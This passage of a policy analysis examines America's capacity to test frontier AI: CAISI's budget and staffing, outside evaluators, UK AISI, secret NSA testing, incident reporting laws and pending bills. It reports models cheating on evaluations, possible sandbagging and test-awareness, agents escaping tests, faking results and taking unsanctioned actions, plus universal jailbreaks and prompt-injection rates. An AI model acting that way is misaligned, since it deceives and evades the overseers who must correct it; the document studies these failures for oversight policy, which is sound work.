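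A shortage of people does matter for that reading, even at rich companies. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider a problem. Many came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked." Reviewing 20,000 cases at 30 minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one full-time employee. AI models can do much of the first reading, but people still have to decide which cases are serious.

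Independent investigators had much less time than that. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, a total of at most 18 person-days. OpenAI decided whether to let them in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI made the connection.

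The delays of 2026 had different causes. Having too few staff for the workload explains most of the backlog in NIST's database and part of the companies' slow review of incidents. Negotiations over access probably explain why CISA got Mythos late. Secrecy kept the NSA's test results from others who could have used them, and Google's decision to keep quiet had the same effect. OpenAI staff had the warnings and decided to carry on.

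### Why nobody has measured the lag

Measuring detection lag would require two dates for each AI incident, when it happened and when somebody able to act found out. Public records often have only the date of the announcement. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, is dated 30 July, when Anthropic published its account. Anyone who took that as the date of the incident would conclude that it became public the day it happened.

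METR has begun to collect better information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

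Even a careful list of incidents would make the average lag look too short, because it omits the ones that take longest to find. A list compiled on 6 August 2026 would have included the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims. It would have omitted Google's three break-ins and the attack on RubyGems, which had all happened in May.

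## Can others do the measuring instead?

No government agency seems to have found any of the developers' break-ins in 2026, while three independent researchers found the attack on RubyGems. A government that has lost measurement capacity might therefore hope that others will do the measuring. The main candidates are non-profit and academic evaluators, allied governments, intelligence agencies, the states, the European Union, and AI tools. All of them already do some of this work well, but most can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

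### Non-profit and academic evaluators

The best argument for non-profit evaluators is that they are free to tell a developer that a favorable result is unreliable. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), METR caught the model cheating so often that METR did not consider the result robust. METR instead relied on other test results and on incident reports that OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model would not fully automate AI research.

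Apollo Research tested the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for deception and was similarly careful. The model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo did not count this as an improvement, because the model might have become less aware of tests or just stopped mentioning them. In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

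Evaluators sometimes agree with the company. Anthropic reports, in one sentence of a system card, that METR's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 were consistent with its view that the model remains well below the company's human researchers. That is reassuring, but a reader can't tell from one sentence how thorough the tests were.

Funding affects how independent these groups are. METR has relied on donations and has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Apollo began on grants and is now a company, so it presumably needs paying customers, most obviously the AI developers. Epoch AI, which collects data on models, chips and data centres, was criticised over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had paid for. OpenAI could see most of the questions, but Epoch disclosed this arrangement only in December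 2024, after mathematicians had written the questions. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open.

The terms of access matter at least as much as the money. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. Access can still be very good. OpenAI gave four private testing organisations more than a month with GPT-5.6 before launch and let them read the reasoning of the monitor that decides what to block, which no real attacker could do. But OpenAI chose the organisations, the dates and the depth of access.

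Researchers without such an arrangement have to work with what is public. Epoch can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images and building permits. Outsiders studying the models themselves often have only the companies' documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The Norwegian research institute assessed how transparent and checkable the reporting is, and did not test the models. Such a comparison can show that a company has begun to disclose less, but not whether its numbers are right.

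Non-profits have skilled staff and good tests, but they lack reliable access to models and sometimes lack full permission to report their findings. They also have no duty to keep testing. If METR's donors lost interest, or its staff decided that another question mattered more, no minister could order it to test the next model.

### Britain's testers and the American request

UK AISI is the strongest substitute for an American testing agency, and its work on GPT-5.6 is probably the best example of what an ally can offer. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work on many forbidden requests. They found some in every round of testing, often within hours, including some that let the model carry out long hacking tasks. OpenAI tried to reproduce and fix each one before launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

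Safeguards were improving, at least until late 2025. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time government testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

The institute also measured GPT-5.6's capabilities. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Americans who want a government assessment of this American model have to rely on the British one.

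OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 has sections on CAISI's biological and cyber evaluations alongside UK AISI's. Officials halted CAISI's publication of model assessments in June, and the GPT-5.6 card in July contained no CAISI findings. Transformer took this absence as a sign that UK AISI was more adept at this work, but the timing is better explained by CAISI losing permission to report than by a lack of skill. CAISI could also have tested GPT-5.6 less.

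This arrangement proved fragile. On 24 September, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

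Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This aim is reasonable, because if a model can break into most networks, a few weeks' head start is valuable and every additional organisation that holds the model could leak it.

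A senior official also told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with how the previous model, Mythos 5, was handled. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations too, after a US government review, but UK AISI was still allowed to test it.

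The request would also have had a downside for Americans. OpenAI could fix the jailbreaks UK AISI found because it heard about them before launch. If UK AISI had to wait until American agencies finished, a company in a hurry would have to delay its launch or go without the British tests.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives responded to questions. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presented findings from pre-deployment testing, so the institute evidently still has models to test early, though some of those tests may predate the request.

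UK AISI lost access to one important model during this episode, though no staff or money, because another government asked a company for a favour. The pause in AISI's riskiest cyber tests also lasted about eight weeks for most work, until around 1 October. Any country relying on Britain would have gone without those tests during that time.

More allies would reduce this risk, but few can contribute much yet. AISI lists a June 2026 joint statement with Germany and a May agreement with Australia's institute, both about working together and sharing what they learn. Sharing methods helps these countries build their own teams, but it doesn't provide a second evaluation of unreleased American models.

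### Secret testing

No civilian evaluator can match intelligence agencies' secure buildings or their secret knowledge of how foreign attackers work. The agencies can also run tests that would be illegal for anyone else. UK AISI's practice networks are smaller and simpler than real ones, but the NSA can test a model against the US government's own classified systems, as it reportedly did with Mythos. If Senator Warner's account of that drill is right, the drill is the best-documented success of secret testing and produced a finding that METR or a university could not have obtained.

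Such agencies can also help institutes that work openly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, supported UK AISI when it rebuilt its testing environment after the July incident.

Hardly anyone can find the mistakes in secret tests, which is the main reason the Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA director's double role under the June executive order. Its proposal would bring in government-funded research centres but leave the final decision with the agencies, much as outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies buy them. Using the centres would take extra time and money, though they already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

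The history of encryption shows why outsiders find it hard to trust secret work even when it is good. For years, they could not tell whether the NSA had acted honestly in its work on two standards. In the 1970s the NSA had a hidden role in designing DES, a national encryption standard, and many cryptographers suspected a backdoor. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful new attack and found that DES resisted it unusually well. Its designers had known about the attack and kept quiet. In the 2000s the NSA promoted a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and cryptographers were suspicious again. This time they were very probably right, and NIST withdrew the standard after the Snowden leaks of 2013.

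Secret testing is also narrow. The order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so they can't show whether a model deceives its users. The wider security review leaves out open-weight models (also reported in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, 2026), even though nobody can recall them once they are released.

An agency could keep its attack methods secret and still publish which models it tested, how many attempts it made and what level of ability it found. The NSA has staff, tests, comparison data and probably the best access, but the public gets almost none of its findings.

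### What developers must report to states and to Brussels

Laws can require companies to hand over information that evaluators would otherwise have to ask for. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could be very useful because federal testing focuses on models close to launch.

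New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office for the purpose within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

The European Union asks for more, requiring developers of the most powerful models to notify the Commission, test the models for serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet these requirements. Companies that sign it promise to send the Office a report on each such model and, in most cases, to let qualified outsiders evaluate it. Most leading developers have signed, but Meta refused.

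The federal government has moved a little in the same direction. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The consequences of not reporting are unclear.

The clearest gain so far is a modest one, that large developers now publish their safety plans because the law requires it and can't quietly stop. Nobody has yet shown that a state or European office used a report to find a danger that other people had missed.

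Staffing is one reason for doubt. California's Office of Emergency Services is best known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes. Its cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, has some technical staff, but they had no way to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Neither California nor New York seems to have published how many people will read the reports. If ten developers each sent four summaries a year, two or three people could read all 40 carefully. But they would have to be good enough to notice when a summary leaves something out, and hiring people with that skill is expensive.

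A state can do much better than this when it has its own instruments. California's air regulator had a laboratory and engineers. When Volkswagen claimed in 2015 to have repaired its diesel cars, the regulator retested them and found that the repair had barely worked. SB 53 gives California information about AI, but not a laboratory or the right to test a model. The EU has that legal right, but only one unit of its AI Office specialises in safety.

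State laws are also easy for Congress to override. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a federal AI bill that would have pre-empted some of them. Transformer reports that most Democrats found this provision too broad, which left the bill with almost no chance of passing in this Congress, but another pre-emption bill could pass.

### AI tools that test AI

If evaluators are scarce and models keep getting better, the obvious answer is to let models do the evaluating, and they already do a lot of it. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one GPU for about 80 years. The best jailbreak it found initially let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. This fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

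OpenAI has also automated forecasts of how a model will behave after release. It takes past conversations with the old model, has the new model write a new last reply to each, and uses software to label the results. It tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with GPT-5.5's real replies. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. The method can detect problems that occur a few times in 100,000 replies, which no human team could find by reading, although OpenAI warns that the labels are less precise for rare behaviour. Only OpenAI can use the method, because no one else has the conversations.

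UK AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing. The automated search was evidently good at fixing the vulnerabilities it found, but less good at finding the ones people would try.

A company's automated tester may also be a poor test of a model that was trained against it. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks*, describes an internal model that attacks OpenAI's other models with hidden or malicious instructions. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and then reported how well GPT-5.6 resisted it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. That rate is impressive, but an attacker that wasn't used in training might succeed more often. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, which hide instructions in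 web pages and other content that an agent reads, the average success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77%.

Anthropic uses one model to judge another. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator examined the model's internal workings, and a judge then scored from 1 to 10 how much awareness of being tested had affected the model's behavior. The score was 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the system card gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema, who writes under a pseudonym, could not measure the effect because Anthropic has the transcripts and the tools.

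It is harder to know whether an automated judge is right. Suppose 1% of transcripts contain a real problem, and the judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts. Out of 10,000 transcripts, it will flag 90 bad ones and 198 clean ones. The measured rate of problems will be 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flags will be false.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for this, but somebody has to measure them. Estimating the 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 clean transcripts with reliable human labels. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours, about three months of work for one person, and a new model may change the error rates. How often the judge misses problems is harder to measure, because people can only check the judge against problems they have found themselves. UK AISI tested its cheating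 monitor against examples its staff had identified by hand, and still described the results as lower bounds.

These people should not all work for the developer. A company that builds the model, the attacker and the judge could make the same mistake in all three, and would have little reason to look for it. AI tools can do much of the testing, but they need access, trustworthy human labels for comparison, and someone outside the company who can say when they don't work.

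### What a combination could replace

There is a good argument that several evaluators are more resilient than one agency, however well funded. A single national agency can be wrong, and it can quickly lose its director, its budget or its permission to publish. The events of 2026 support this argument. After officials stopped CAISI from publishing assessments of American models, UK AISI continued to publish its own. METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face while UK AISI's riskiest tests were on hold.

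After UK AISI's own incident, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses on the same day (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026; AISI, 2026). Having both helped readers because Anthropic had reason to defend its model and UK AISI had reason to defend its test.

Using several evaluators helps only to the extent that they miss different problems. Suppose three evaluators each miss 40% of serious problems. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a problem only 6% of the time (0.4³). But suppose no evaluator can see a quarter of the problems, for instance because they occur only in a version that the developer keeps to itself, and each evaluator independently misses 20% of the rest. Each still misses 40% overall (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2), but all three now miss a problem about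 26% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2³). A legal right to see the hidden version would then help much more than a fourth evaluator, who would still be unable to see that quarter of the problems.

This is roughly the situation in AI testing. METR, Apollo, UK AISI and CAISI have different skills and loyalties, but all depend on voluntary access to largely the same few companies. How well they could replace a public measurer therefore depends on the task.

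| Task | Best combination | Could it replace a national public measurer? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what released models can do | Non-profits, universities and AI tools | Mostly, if donors keep paying |
| Finding holes in safeguards before release | UK AISI, private testers and automated attacks | Largely, for as long as developers and the White House allow it |
| Comparing a model with secret knowledge of attackers | The NSA, with cleared outside assessors | No, this has to stay inside government |
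| Spotting patterns in incidents across companies | State and EU offices, with non-profit investigators | Partly, if the offices hire people who can question what they receive |
| Measuring effects on jobs, roads and hospitals | Private data checked against official figures | No, because private data needs official figures to correct it |

The case for relying on others is strongest for the work in the first two rows, and a government short of money could reasonably leave much of it to them. It would still need a few people of its own who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. If UK AISI and a developer disagree about a model a week before its launch, a minister needs someone who works for neither to explain which is more likely to be right.

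## What would rebuild the capacity, and at what cost?

Congress set up its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to explain technical disputes to its members. A board split equally between the two parties oversaw it. By 1995 the office had 143 full-time employees and a budget of about $22 million, a little under $50 million in today's money. That year a new Republican majority stopped OTA's funding to show that it would cut Congress's own costs first, and the office closed in September.

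Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so reopening it would take only an appropriation. Supporters have failed to get one for three decades. The House voted down several proposals to restart the office with a few million dollars, including one in 2018 that failed by 217 votes to 195. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final budget did not include it.

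GAO, Congress's audit office, partly filled the gap. In 2019 it opened a science and technology team, which grew to more than 100 people within a few years. This gave Congress a comparable number of experts again about 25 years after OTA closed, though the GAO team also does audits, which OTA did not. The partial replacement probably made it harder to argue for reviving OTA.

OTA had no funding even though a law authorised it. CAISI has funding, but Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop pointed out in June 2026. Advocates want CAISI to have both funding and a law of its own.

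### What a larger CAISI would cost

IFP made the most detailed estimate, working out how many people the centre would need for each task the White House's AI Action Plan gives it. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200. Multiplying that by 1.8, roughly NIST's own ratio of running costs to salaries, gives about $351,000 per person. Dividing IFP's dollar amounts by that figure gives the headcounts below.

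| Step | Cost per year | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Support staff, one for every 6 to 10 of the above | $5.2–8.7 million | 15–25 |
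| Other overheads, 10% of everything so far | $5.7–6.1 million | |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of the new total | $6.3–6.7 million | |
| Computing, 8% of the same total | $5.0–5.3 million | |
| **Total** | **$74–79 million** | **163–173** |

IFP's own total for an "equipped" CAISI is $84 million. The difference presumably reflects more managers and support staff than IFP's published ratios imply. Each employee costs about $456,000 a year, including overheads, contracts and computing, so $84 million pays for roughly 184 people. A "limited" CAISI at $26 million would have about 57 people. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but would have little time for the intelligence agencies or industry.

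The administration has already asked for the limited version. Its fiscal 2027 budget request, prepared before Claude Mythos came out, included $27 million for CAISI. Of that, $16 million was for expansion, mainly to test frontier models faster and do more work on Chinese ones. So the disagreement now is mostly about whether CAISI needs the other $57 million.

Computing looks like the weakest part of IFP's estimate. About $5 million may be plenty for today's tests, but UK AISI's results suggest that the number of tokens needed for the most demanding tests grows several-fold each year. If CAISI's computing bill only doubled each year, it would still reach $40 million in three years, almost half the equipped budget.

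*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal that uses mid-2025 figures, puts the cost of an enlarged centre, "CAISI+", at $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The proposed technical staff of 80 to 150 is no larger than IFP's. Most of the difference in cost comes from adding a computing facility secure enough to keep out the best foreign hackers, a research programme, and an emergency role that includes warning the president directly.

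The facility is expensive because it must be secure. It might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, a tiny number by AI companies' standards, but some tests require the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and anyone who stole the weights would have the model. Spread over five years, the setup cost would add $31 million to $55 million a year. FAS suggests starting with borrowed space at the Department of Energy's laboratories, which already have secure computers.

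Both estimates come from people who want CAISI to grow, and no neutral body seems to have published one. UK AISI's budget of $80 million to $90 million is some evidence that IFP's figure is realistic, but the two aren't independent because IFP used UK AISI's staffing as a guide. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That comparison means little, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

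Commerce could find some of the money without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP says NIST's leaders can redirect roughly 70% of it. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that redirectable money. But the increase would come from laboratories that have already lost hundreds of people, and NIST's other AI work could suffer.

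### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write CAISI into law, rename it again, and authorise $20 million a year. Authorisation only permits the funding, and Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriation. OTA closed because Congress stopped appropriating money for it.

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the amount from $20 million to $100 million, then withdrew it. He called $20 million "insufficient" but admitted that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. At IFP's cost per person, $20 million would pay for about 44 people.

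Perhaps the bill's most useful provision, which costs nothing, would guarantee CAISI's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send findings straight to the National Security Council. Officials could still ignore the findings, but it would be harder for them to say they hadn't seen them. The bill is otherwise cautious. Access to models would stay voluntary, CAISI would get no power to regulate, and the arrangement would expire after five years.

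A Senate bill with similar aims, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would also write the centre into law, extend NIST's authority to hire technical experts through 2035 and set security rules for temporary fellows from outside government (Congress.wiki, 2026).

Obernolte and Lori Trahan's far more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given CAISI $300 million over three years and let it pay some experts more than the normal federal limit, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It would also have moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. The bill's plan to override state AI laws had put off most Democrats, so the sponsors began to introduce parts of it separately.

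The proposal for auditors returned in July in the FRONTIER Act. The bill would have a new under secretary of commerce license them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain an auditor. The auditor could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding.

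These auditors would have much better access than CAISI has now, including to records of what models do inside the company. But the developer would retain the auditor and presumably pay it, the same arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The sponsors seem to have anticipated this problem, because the bill would require GAO to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry. Requiring the under secretary to assign auditors to developers at random would do more to protect their independence than an annual report, and would cost almost nothing.

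Transformer reported in July that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with publishing bad news about American products. The Department of Energy has secure computers and long experience with dangerous technology. But its secretary also answers to the president, so a move there wouldn't protect CAISI from the White House. The committee's bill would only permit the commerce secretary to study a move within Commerce.

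| Route | Money for CAISI | Access to models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year authorised | Voluntary | Approved in committee, no sign of a floor vote |
| Senate bill to codify CAISI | Depends on later appropriations | Mostly voluntary programmes | Not law |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million a year | Licensed private auditors | Stalled as a package, with parts now in separate bills |
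| FRONTIER Act | Would still need appropriations | Compulsory, but for private auditors | No sign of movement since its referral to two House committees in July |
| Moving CAISI out of NIST | No separate estimate | No change by itself | Under discussion |
| OpenAI's blueprint | "Sufficient funding", with no figure | Compulsory before release | A company's proposal |

Any of the bills that Congress hasn't passed by the start of January will lapse. In September, senators discussed whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

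The next Congress may be more willing to act, though the president can still veto its bills. Dille (2026) notes in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats take over the majority in January. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that 26 House members founded a caucus on AI safety in November. Seven of them are Republicans, which Smalley considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI.

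### OpenAI's deadline

On 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, OpenAI proposed mandatory testing. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI had the staff to do it. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for example because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

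In a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that such a rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". In the queueing example, a testing team that loses a quarter of its capacity misses a 30-day deadline about three times in five. Under OpenAI's proposal, models that miss the deadline could go on sale untested. A government could therefore weaken the rule without changing the law, by leaving vacancies unfilled.

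The United States has tried a default like this before. A 1938 law let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the period. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly telling its maker that the application was incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. The rule worked in that case because Kelsey had the time and confidence to ask for more evidence. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for the FDA's approval.

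OpenAI reasonably worries that an evaluator that can delay a release indefinitely might do so out of caution, poor management or political pressure. As a compromise, Khan proposes giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline, or guaranteeing it enough funding to meet the deadline. Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published one that would let the government block or reverse a release that fails its tests. That would make the rule much stronger, but mistakes in testing would also do much more harm.

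Khan also questions OpenAI's plan for CAISI to certify private assessors. Governments usually certify outside assessors when there are too many products for officials to examine. There are about five frontier developers, so government staff might do the work sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety. If Congress did so before CAISI had working tests, the country would lose California's reporting rules and have nothing ready to replace them.

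### Could the companies pay?

Drug companies have paid for part of the FDA's reviews since 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. In return, the FDA promises faster reviews, with a set time for most applications, as it does for medical devices. The fees paid for many more reviewers, and GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

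The evidence on safety is mixed. GAO found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from about 3.1% in the eight years before the fees to about 3.5% in the eight years after. But Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated that patients gained more years of life from faster access than they could have lost through weaker safety. So the fees seem to have done more good than harm, though the deadlines may have caused some rushed decisions.

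Fees give the industry influence over the FDA's performance goals, though they don't buy approval, since a company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug. The agency negotiates these goals with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the programme, and companies naturally care most about speed. For the first ten years, the FDA couldn't use the fees to monitor drugs already on the market. The fees therefore got drugs on sale sooner but did little to help anyone discover sooner that a drug was harmful.

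AI developers could easily afford a similar fee. If five of them split $84 million, each would pay about $17 million. That is about 0.5% of yearly AI development costs for a company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold. But losing one of the five would remove a fifth of the budget, so Congress would have to set the fee by law and guarantee the rest.

The bigger obstacle is that, under OpenAI's proposal, AI developers would gain little from paying for more testers. Drug companies need the FDA's permission to sell, so they benefit when it has enough staff. An AI developer could release its model anyway when an understaffed CAISI ran late, and a less scrupulous one might prefer that the testers stay overloaded.

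### Pay, secondments, access and publication

Higher pay mainly addresses the loss of expertise. The House committee's bill would let CAISI pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. That is about $95,000 above IFP's assumed salary, so the extra cost for all 15 would be about $1.4 million a year before overheads. This is cheap for what it could do, because losing even a few people who are good at elicitation would hurt CAISI badly. The higher salary still wouldn't match what AI companies pay, and 15 posts would cover only about a tenth of the technical staff in IFP's equipped CAISI.

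Secondments, in which people from companies or universities work in government for a year or two, bring in current skills much faster. OpenAI proposes these tours of duty, along with the quick hiring rules that the CHIPS Act programme used. But if everybody came for two years, half the staff would leave every year. Secondments also increase dependence on industry, since an evaluator who expects to return to a developer has a reason to judge it leniently. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal has no rules on recusal or on how soon someone can go back to industry. Secondments work best as an addition to a permanent team that is large enough to teach newcomers and retain what they learn.

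Compulsory access does the most to reduce dependence on companies' data. It also shortens detection lag where the delay comes from negotiating with a developer, as it probably did when CISA had to wait for Mythos. The right of access would have to cover the logs of internal tests, because those logs held the evidence of this summer's break-ins. None of the plans would give CAISI this right. The committee's bill keeps access voluntary and forbids any government from using what companies share to regulate them. This approach has some merit, since developers may be franker with people who can't punish them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for compulsory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

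Protected publication would get findings sooner to people who can act on them and give the public something to compare with system cards. Under the House bill, the director "may" publish evaluations. That wording wouldn't have prevented the halt in June, because the director answers to the commerce secretary and could be instructed not to publish. The bill also forbids CAISI to reveal information from a developer without the developer's consent. A developer might argue that this covers test results for a model it had supplied.

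A better rule could follow the example of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which announces its release dates in advance so that any delay is obvious. CAISI could be required to publish a summary within, say, 60 days of a model's release, listing the tests it ran, the number of attempts and the overall results. It could leave out dangerous details as long as it said so and explained why. This would cost very little, and officials could still keep genuine secrets.

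These remedies partly depend on one another. A right to inspect millions of pages of logs is of little use without people to read them, and well-paid experts may leave if officials suppress their work. But access and publication mostly require a change in the law, while pay and computing require money every year. If Congress can agree on only a small budget, it makes sense to hire a few very good people and give them strong rights to inspect records and publish their findings.

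### The case against expansion

The most practical objection is that a larger CAISI might fail at its new jobs. It would have to develop tests, set standards, certify assessors and work out how to measure AI that improves itself, all at once. Khan warns that new agencies often disappoint when they take on several unfamiliar tasks at the same time. To grow from a few dozen staff to 184, CAISI would also have to recruit from a very small pool of specialists. Some would come from METR, UK AISI or the developers' own safety teams, weakening those groups.

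Others doubt that government should do this work. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers the FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors because they can adapt as AI changes, whereas technical standards fixed in law go out of date. This is a good argument against detailed statutory standards, but it is less persuasive against a larger CAISI, since the government would need its own experts to judge whether an auditor deserves its licence.

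A bigger CAISI could also be abused. In a later report on AI that automates AI research, IFP repeats its request for at least $84 million but advises against creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. The administration has already removed a CAISI director after four days and taken two Anthropic models off the market. If officials control which results the public sees, a bigger CAISI would give them more material to reward one developer and punish another. This risk is a serious reason to settle the publication rules before increasing the budget, but a weaker reason not to increase it.

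More money for testing also doesn't help much when officials ignore the results, as they apparently did with CAISI's tests in June. Anyone proposing to spend another $57 million a year should be able to say which decisions the extra testing would inform and who would have to read the results before making them.
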